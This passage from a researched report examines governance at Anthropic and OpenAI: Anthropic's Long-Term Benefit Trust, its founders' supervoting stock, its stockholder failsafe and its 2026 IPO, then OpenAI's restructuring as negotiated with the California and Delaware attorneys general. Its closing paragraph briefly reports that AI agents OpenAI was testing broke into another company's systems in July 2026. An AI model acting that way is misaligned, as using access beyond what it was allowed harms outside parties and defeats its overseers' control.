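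If an estimate of Anthropic's fundraising is right, the Trust probably had the right to more board seats well before it used them. One of the milestones in Anthropic's certificate depended on when its board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. The post also cites the estimate, which put the total raised at $13.7 billion by November 2024.

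The Trust soon lost its majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. By October 7 the trustees had not replaced him, although the Trust still had the right to a majority. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi, apparently elected by preferred investors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In his post, loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

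The trustees also changed their own membership. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for research on banks' role in financial crises. Bernanke said that the effects of AI would depend partly on the institutions people build around it. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah was still chair.

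In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. How serious this is depends on what trustees have to do. A central banker has experience of institutions that must make unpopular decisions under pressure, which helps in choosing directors and backing them in a dispute. Judging independently whether a company has tested a model adequately takes different knowledge.

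Outsiders can see little of the trustees' work beyond these appointments. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a short commentary by the Trust. Anthropic says it will publish such a report every year, while Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

### The stockholders' failsafe

The Trust's designers did not want to make it permanent. In Anthropic's view, such a structure should be hard to undo when the stakes are high, but people rarely get something like it right on the first try. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its rights in a material way:

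- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees and directors whom they had chosen could have rewritten the rules between themselves.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Morley and colleagues call the last of these a failsafe meant to protect stockholders from the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow as people gained experience with the Trust and the technology became more powerful.

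There is a reasonable case for a failsafe, because trustees choose their own successors and no voter or investor can remove them. Without one, nobody could correct a Trust that had become incompetent or begun using its power for its members' own ends. But the failsafe gives the power to correct the trustees to stockholders, whose financial interests the trustees may need to resist. AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

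How strong the objection is depends on the threshold, which Anthropic did not publish for a long time. AI Lab Watch later obtained several versions of the certificate of incorporation from Delaware. One provision set two alternative stockholder thresholds. The first, as quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required a vote of the founders' stock, at least half of the preferred stock from the first major funding round, and at least 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85% of all votes, excluding the Trust's.

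An 85% threshold would be hard to meet, since any group with more than 15% of the votes could block it. But AI Lab Watch was not sure this provision was the failsafe Anthropic had described. If it was, the post argued, Anthropic's description was odd and misleading. The failsafe might instead have been in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust.

In the version of the certificate in force in October 2026, loops found no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust. The certificate did allow Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dismantle the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. The certificate also referred to a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might bind the Trust in its choice of directors.

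Less than three weeks later, Anthropic made the trust agreement public by filing it, along with the founders' agreement, as an exhibit to its application to sell shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This answered much of the complaint about secrecy, but not the complaint that stockholders might have too much power over the trustees. The balance of power among stockholders was also about to change.

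### Founder LLC and the five share classes

Anthropic published seven drafts of its registration statement, or S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares them. In the first draft, the Trust's Class T stock was the only special source of control, and a later draft added special stock for the founders. Weinberg and Pau (2026) had reported the plan in August in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their sources said it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside stockholders' pressure.

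Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general votes | None |
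| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

General matters include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of these directors and preferred investors elected one. Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023 to give their views direct representation on the board "into the future". Under the new share structure, Founder LLC can decide all three elections, so investors cannot elect anyone the founders oppose.

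Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share while they remain a continuing founder, so any four control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, according to the Legal 500. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

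The founders' 50.1% of the general votes does not fall if they sell stock or the company issues more, and it has no expiry date. Their financial stake is much smaller. According to figures in Financial Express, the revised prospectus attributed about 1.7 billion Class A shares to them, roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the time of the offering. That count includes some options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on others' behalf. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, so their total share of the general votes is above 50.1%. Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities.

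Founders of large technology companies often keep control through special stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's structure with theirs and with the New York Times's. Anthropic's structure is unusual because it also has a trust that picks most of the board. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

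Because the Trust can elect most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some governance requirements. It uses one exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee, where other listed companies normally need independent directors. The audit and compensation committees still have only independent directors. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on a separate safety and risk committee.

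The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that, under the S-1, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ceased to exist. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election replaces only about a third of the directors. Most large American companies have given it up. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the board splits, since no other voting bloc would have nearly as much power.

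Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission could gain control of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit, but this protection is limited because public benefit corporation law leaves directors so much freedom.

### The November 2026 offering

Anthropic completed the offering on these terms. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its announced range, and trading opened the next day at $111.50. Investors bought about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was more than SpaceX's $75 billion base offering in June, but less than SpaceX's $85.7 billion total, which included extra shares its underwriters had an option to sell. Six companies, including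 Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic stock privately. The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar awards.

Nearly all the shares in the IPO were new. The co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, which at $83 each comes to almost $2 billion. They agreed not to sell more for up to a year. Most other existing holders accepted limits on selling for up to 180 days, although employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

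### Can the founders overrule the Trust?

Accounts of Anthropic's S-1 differ on whether the founders can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz, writing two days after Anthropic published the filing, concluded that they can if the employees join them. Financial Express presents the founders' votes and the Trust's control of the board as separate powers and mentions no way for one to override the other. The S-1's cover pages are consistent with both accounts. Anthropic wrote there that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, and that employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters". Those matters could include changing or ending the Trust.

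Mowshowitz's reading is more specific and fits the 2023 design, in which stockholders always had some way to override the trustees. If he is right, the founders' new share has changed how the failsafe works. In 2023 the danger was that investors might use it to remove trustees who cost them money. If the failsafe counts general votes, investors can no longer do this alone, because they have only 49.9% between them. The Trust is then safer from investors but more exposed to the seven founders, at least if they can win over the staff.

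Employees might be a check on the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and their Class E stock pays them nothing, so it gives them no direct financial reason to vote a particular way. But most also own ordinary shares or options, and they work for the founders. Rijo reports that Class E stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival, so employees who resign in protest and join one also give up their votes.

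Accounts also differ on how freely the Trust can fill its seats. The Tech Portal and Bilanz report that it elects four of the seven directors. According to others, it needs consent to fill the seventh seat, and the word "generally" in the S-1 allows for such an exception. If the Trust can choose only three directors on its own, they need one more vote for a majority.

### An example: replacing the chief executive

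Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei after a dispute over safety and want a new chief executive, while all seven founders want him to stay. Suppose also that the Trust can freely elect four directors, that a majority of the five trustees can act for it, and that the other three directors side with the founders.

| Step | Who votes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees decide to seek a change | Five trustees | At least 3 of 5 in favor |
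| The board votes, but one Trust-elected director disagrees | Seven directors | 3 for dismissal, 4 against |
| The trustees replace that director | The single Class T share | 1 to 0; Founder LLC has no vote |
| The board votes again | Seven directors | 4 for dismissal, 3 against |
| The founders try to override the Trust | Stockholders, under the failsafe | Depends on the threshold |

The founders' 50.1% vote covers only general stockholder matters, and the board chooses the chief executive, so the founders could not use their vote to stop the board from dismissing Amodei as chief executive. They could, however, use it to keep him on the board as a director, and his successor would then answer to a board that included him.

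If one of the Trust's four seats were empty, as in October 2026, the first count would be 3 to 3 even if every Trust-elected director voted in favor, and the motion would fail. The trustees would need to fill the vacancy first. If that required the consent of someone who sided with the founders, the trustees could not win on their own votes.

The votes needed to override the trustees are the hardest part to calculate. If the 85% threshold from the earlier certificate applied to the new share structure, Founder LLC would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9 from holders of Class A stock, or about 70% of their votes. The founders' own Class A shares would count toward this, but the founders would still need broad support from outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right that employees' support is enough, however, the founders could reverse the trustees' decision without any outside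 investor's vote.

Amodei's opponents would also face the kind of practical leverage that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. He runs the company with his co-founders, including his sister, who is its president, and employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. In other respects Anthropic's trustees would be better placed than those directors were. Amazon, Broadcom and Google all supply or finance computing capacity, so no single supplier has the hold that Microsoft had over OpenAI. The trustees can also replace directors without first winning a vote among people who work for the company.

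Anthropic's finances limit what a new chief executive could do differently. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the Tech Portal. Almost $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before the offering, so it could survive a delay of some months to an important product, but a much longer slowdown would be harder. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so lower sales might reduce Anthropic's financing.

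Nobody has tested the structure in this way, and other companies offer little experience to go on. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Harvard's Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that had ever installed mission guardians with power to override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Two locks or one?

Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped" to look after the mission. A structural argument for it doesn't depend on their judgment. A PBC can drop the public benefit from its certificate only if both the board and the stockholders approve. At Anthropic, the Trust chooses most of the board, and the founders hold most of the general votes. As long as the Trust stays in place and the directors it chooses share its aims, those directors and the founders can each block the other from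 abandoning the mission by that route, and public investors can't do it without both.

Founder control also makes a takeover much harder. Anthropic warned investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors. Investors may lose their best chance to sell at a high price, but this protection is part of the purpose for a company that worries about powerful AI ending up with an authoritarian government or a reckless owner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The founders' share gives him a better chance of keeping that promise against investors' wishes, but it gives nobody the means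 to enforce it.

Critics object that Anthropic's structure concentrates power. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) says the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but warns that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. Anthropic told investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

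The founders' own wealth is a further difficulty. At the offering price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. The Trust separates control from money because its members gain nothing when the share price rises, but the founders gain a great deal. They may care more about the mission than the money, and they need another billion less than most employees or investors do. Still, the structure relies on the founders' character to resist a financial temptation that it removes for the trustees.

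Founder control therefore helps against some dangers and adds to others. If the main threat to Anthropic's mission comes from investors who want faster growth, the founders' votes are a second safeguard. But the founders might themselves misjudge a risk, or persuade themselves that safety requires staying ahead of every rival. If that is the main threat, their votes protect the people who need checking, and the Trust is the only check within the company's structure. A failsafe that the founders can use with their employees' support would then leave the trustees weak against management, even if they remained strong against investors.

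## What did the attorneys general change in OpenAI's restructuring?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who answer mainly to one another, OpenAI's directors also answer to two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because a charity controls the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the charity's control of the business. After both officials reviewed the plan, OpenAI kept that control in a weaker form. The charity appoints the directors of the business, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model. But the charity lost its claim to all profits above a cap, and the mission now comes before profit only in decisions about safety and security.

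### Why two state officials had a say

OpenAI incorporated as a charity in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and registered in California, where it worked. A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue them. State law therefore gives that task to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

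In the memorandum of understanding that ended his review, the California Attorney General (2025) cited a state law that makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

Either attorney general could investigate OpenAI and go to court if the nonprofit's directors breached their duties, for example by accepting too little for the charity's assets. It is less clear whether either could forbid a restructuring without going to court. OpenAI's opponents cited actions that officials took in the 1990s against nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies. OpenAI replied that those actions relied on statutes that did not apply to it, such as a California law on the sale of health facilities. Without a similar law for AI companies, an official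 who wanted to block the deal would probably have needed a court order.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have been costly for OpenAI, because investors had tied their funding to the restructuring. The Fletcher School reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business. SoftBank later made $22.5 billion of funding depend on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). These conditions probably gave the two attorneys general more bargaining power than their legal case alone would have.

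Not For Private Gain explained to the attorneys general in May 2025 that their authority covered the nonprofit's board, and covered the business only as far as the board controlled it. They could not order the directors of an independent public benefit corporation to put its purpose ahead of profit, and charity law gave them no power to set safety standards for AI companies generally. So if the nonprofit gave up control, they would lose most of their oversight of OpenAI.

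### The December 2024 plan and its opponents

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after OpenAI's intentions became public. On December 27, OpenAI (2024) published its plan. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of those shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

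OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to provide the money it now needed but wanted conventional shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. That restriction was deliberate, since OpenAI had made its first investors agree in 2019 that the mission came before their returns.

Former staff and competitors objected to the restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of AI policy, warned that a well-funded nonprofit on the side could leave the corporation free to become a "normal company". He argued that the original mission should also govern product decisions such as pricing and safety measures. Meta urged California's attorney general to block the conversion, according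 to The News International.

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a sham bid by a competitor, but the offer made the December plan harder to defend. Press reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. Directors who gave up control for that amount would have had to explain why they had refused Musk's higher offer.

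Two campaigns in April then asked the attorneys general for different things. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They no longer trusted OpenAI to act as a charity, so they wanted him to stop the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and move those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

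The campaign Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee, wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI. The campaign argued in *An Open Letter* that control over how AGI is developed was essential to the charity's purpose. Giving up that control, it said, would violate the directors' duty to the public and exceed their powers under the certificate of incorporation, however much the charity received in return.

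### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to give this account, since OpenAI still needed the officials' cooperation and the officials wanted credit. But the change gave the officials much of what they wanted, and OpenAI had defended the opposite plan four months earlier.

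The attorneys general may not have been the only reason the nonprofit kept control. Not For Private Gain cites a February Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Some form of nonprofit control might therefore have survived without the attorneys general, although it might have served mainly to protect OpenAI's managers from Musk.

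The restructuring removed the profit cap. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI projects. The argument is partly reasonable, because competition makes enormous profits less likely for any one company. But if no company could earn enough to reach the cap, keeping it would have cost investors little. Their wish to remove it suggests that some thought such profits were possible, though they also wanted shares that were easier to value.

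Not For Private Gain answered on May 12 that the promised control could be much weaker than before. The nonprofit might only elect and remove directors rather than manage the business, and those directors would have to balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their successors would have the same duty to balance. The campaign asked for a clause in the new company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above everything else. It also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives, or for equally strong outside enforcement.

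OpenAI replied to the April petition on May 15, telling Bonta that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion or would lose control of OpenAI's core work. This described the new plan accurately, but the petitioners had written while the December plan was still in force. The reversal also let OpenAI tell Musk that his price for control no longer mattered, because the nonprofit was not giving up control.

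OpenAI's other arguments did not depend on the reversal. It said the charity's assets were now mainly its financial interests in the capped-profit company, and that nobody had diverted these to private use. It also pointed out that a charity may properly own a business with commercial partners, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

Negotiations continued through the summer. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, dated September 11, Taylor (2025) put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion and promised that the new company's charter would tie safety decisions to the mission. The consumer group Public Citizen urged both officials to reject that plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever its legal form. OpenAI gave California formal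 notice of the transaction in October and reached its agreement with the state on October 27. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

### What the 2025 agreements require

Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph and found few differences in their terms. One is that OpenAI must notify California before moving a headquarters out of the state.

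The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group through special shares called Class N stock. These give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint Group's directors and also let it remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Group's certificate of incorporation also lets two-thirds of stockholders remove a director, though they may remove no more than a third of Group's board in any 12 months.

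Stockholders would find it difficult to remove a director at first. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the initial holdings at 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, supporters need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they cannot get without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Still, a director who wanted to favor the mission at stockholders' expense would know that the stockholders had a way to retaliate.

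Class N stock also gives the Foundation vetoes. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to weaken the rights of Class N stock or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. All these protections last only while the Foundation keeps the stock, which its board may decide to give up. They therefore constrain Group and its investors much more than they constrain the Foundation's own directors.

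The certificate's most unusual term requires Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. In other decisions they have only the ordinary balancing duty. For example, if a model might help criminals break into computer networks, the directors may not count lost revenue as a reason to release it, but they may consider revenue when deciding what to charge for a safe model.

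The rule excludes one kind of reason from directors' decisions but does not determine what they decide. A director could still vote for a risky release because they sincerely believe OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to make AGI beneficial. The line between safety and business decisions is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

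The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and has an "effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so the officials preserved an existing power, whereas the December plan had given the nonprofit no part in safety decisions.

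The committee's chair may not sit on Group's board but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, was the first chair under the agreements. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that nearly all the people who are supposed to supervise Group's directors are Group directors themselves.

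The agreements address this conflict mainly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take an annual course on their duties to each, taught by Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of Group's directors must also be independent, as determined by Group's board. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment.

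Other terms give the Foundation and the public more information. Group must supply the Foundation with the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

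Finally, the Foundation must give the attorneys general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for Group, or a material cut in the rights of Class N stock. In California the period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review it. The notice gives the officials time to decide whether to sue, but no veto. A share sale that reduced the Foundation's percentage stake without affecting control would not require notice.

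### Promises, representations and unpublished documents

California's agreement lists its terms under the heading "Representations", followed by the words "It is therefore agreed", so OpenAI was both vouching for facts about the new structure and making promises. The duties to publish reports, hold meetings, give notice and separate a second director are clearly promises. Other terms, such as the powers of Class N stock and the committee's authority, mostly describe the structure. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so a false description could undermine his commitment not to object.

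The parties to the agreement are California's attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The agreement sets no fine or other specific penalty for a breach. OpenAI Group is not a party, and OpenAI filed Group's certificate only the day after the agreement. If Group failed to publish a report, California would presumably have to act against the Foundation, which can replace Group's directors.

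Some terms have legal force of their own. The Foundation's appointment rights and the rule on safety decisions are in Group's certificate, so they bind its directors under corporate law. The committee's approval right and the Foundation's access to staff and technology depend on contracts between the Foundation and Group.

The OpenAI Charter has weaker legal standing. Group must publish it as the principles it will use to pursue the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who told the Financial Times that this was one of the key concessions. But the campaign points out that OpenAI did not put the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project into Group's certificate, which it needed to do to make the promise legally binding.

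Outsiders can read California's agreement, Delaware's statement and Group's certificate. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not published several other documents by September 2026, including the contract that gives the committee its approval right, the agreement on staff and resources, and the nonprofit board's resolution of September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's powers. California was entitled to a copy of the approval contract. Without these documents, the public cannot tell how OpenAI defines a safety or security decision, and the strongest terms in the agreements depend on that definition.

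### Trading the cap for shares

In the recapitalization, the nonprofit exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for 26% of OpenAI Group's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares.

In a simple model, whether the exchange helps the charity depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let V be that total, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under the old caps. The old nonprofit would have received V − C if V was greater than C, and otherwise nothing. The Foundation now receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, so the charity gains from the exchange if V is below C/0.74 and loses if V is above it.

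OpenAI has not published C, so any figure is an assumption. If C is $1 trillion, the break-even point is about $1.35 trillion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| About $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
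| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The lower the cap, the less OpenAI would have had to distribute before the old terms paid the nonprofit more than the new ones. If C were $250 billion, the lowest figure consistent with the unofficial digest of court filings from Musk's lawsuit, that threshold would have been about $338 billion. But at least part of the cap was due to grow by 20% a year. If all of it grew at that rate, a $250 billion cap would pass $1 trillion in eight years.

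OpenAI's value at the time, about $500 billion, is not enough to determine whether the exchange was fair, because very different prospects can produce the same valuation. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, for an average of $500 billion. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim would be worthless and the new shares would be worth $130 billion. Now suppose it had a 5% chance of paying out $10 trillion, the kind of outcome the cap was designed for, and a 95% chance of paying nothing. The average payout would still be $500 billion and the new shares would still be worth $130 billion, but the old claim would be worth $450 billion on average.

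The model leaves out the nonprofit's old capped stake, which a 2023 press report put at about 2%, so it makes the old terms look slightly worse than they were. It also ignores the new terms' advantage in timing. The old claim might have paid nothing for decades, while the Foundation can sell shares or borrow against them much earlier. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. He announced that the Foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no date for spending it.

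The warrant would restore some of what the charity lost, but only in the most profitable futures. OpenAI says that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and nothing from the warrant otherwise. The number of shares will depend on how far the price exceeds the target, but OpenAI has not said how many there will be. With no change in the number of shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. If OpenAI paid out that much and C was $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received 80% of it under the old structure. The warrant would have to roughly triple the Foundation's 26% stake to match that.

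But dilution lowers the Foundation's percentage when Group issues new shares to investors or employees, unless the Foundation gets more shares too. If new shares made up a fifth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would become 20.8%, and the break-even point in the example would drop from $1.35 trillion to $1.26 trillion. The Foundation might still gain in dollars if the new money made the company more valuable, and new investors would also have added to C under the old structure. California's agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake, but Class N stock keeps its voting power however small that stake becomes.

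Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. That is fair, but the old arrangement had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit's claim to leftover profits was valuable only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The larger change was for investors, who can now make uncapped gains from a risky success.

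### How people judged the result

The attorneys general judged the deal mainly by whether it protected the charity. Jennings said she had wanted the safety mission to come first and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly on money and access to technology. She hired the investment bank Moelis to help assess the deal. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California.

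Both states also had local interests. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs, taxes and OpenAI's growth in the state. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised his state's agreement partly because it reinforced Delaware's leading position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). These interests gave both states a reason to settle on terms that OpenAI could accept, though they don't show that the officials neglected the wider public.

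Taylor wrote that OpenAI made several changes because of the discussions and that the changes left both the company and the public better off. He claimed that the new structure had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That claim is hard to support because OpenAI's earlier structure put the mission first in every decision.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission. The table draws on its comparison of the three structures.

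| | Structure before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appointments, shared power of removal, safety approvals |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The nonprofit has only the powers in the row above |
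| What is its financial claim? | A small stake and all profits above the caps | A stake reported at $30 billion | 26% of the shares and a warrant |

The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI drew less public attention than the cap. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market if it thought that would serve humanity better. According to Not For Private Gain, the new terms removed that exclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

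The attorneys general have less legal authority over the business than before, because the Foundation controls less of it. But Not For Private Gain said their oversight might become more active in practice, since they now have specific terms to check and regular meetings.

Critics compare the result with OpenAI's original commitments, and by that standard the public lost a great deal. But the officials had to decide whether to let this transaction go ahead, and Bonta's agreement required only that it be financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, which a good estimate of present value might satisfy. The agreement did not address whether the public should keep its claim to most of the profits in the unlikely case where they would be largest.

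The attorneys general got most of the governance changes that Not For Private Gain had requested in May, but the changes apply only to safety and security. Their effect depends heavily on the directors who serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The campaign said it would watch for a qualified new Foundation director, an independent chief executive for the Foundation, and full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee.

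## Has the nonprofit constrained OpenAI since the restructuring?

The OpenAI Foundation has kept its formal powers over the company since October 2025, but there is little public evidence that it has used them. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. In September 2026 the Foundation added a second director who has no seat on the company's board, but nine of its eleven directors also govern the company they are supposed to supervise. It is also not publicly known what the committee did before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

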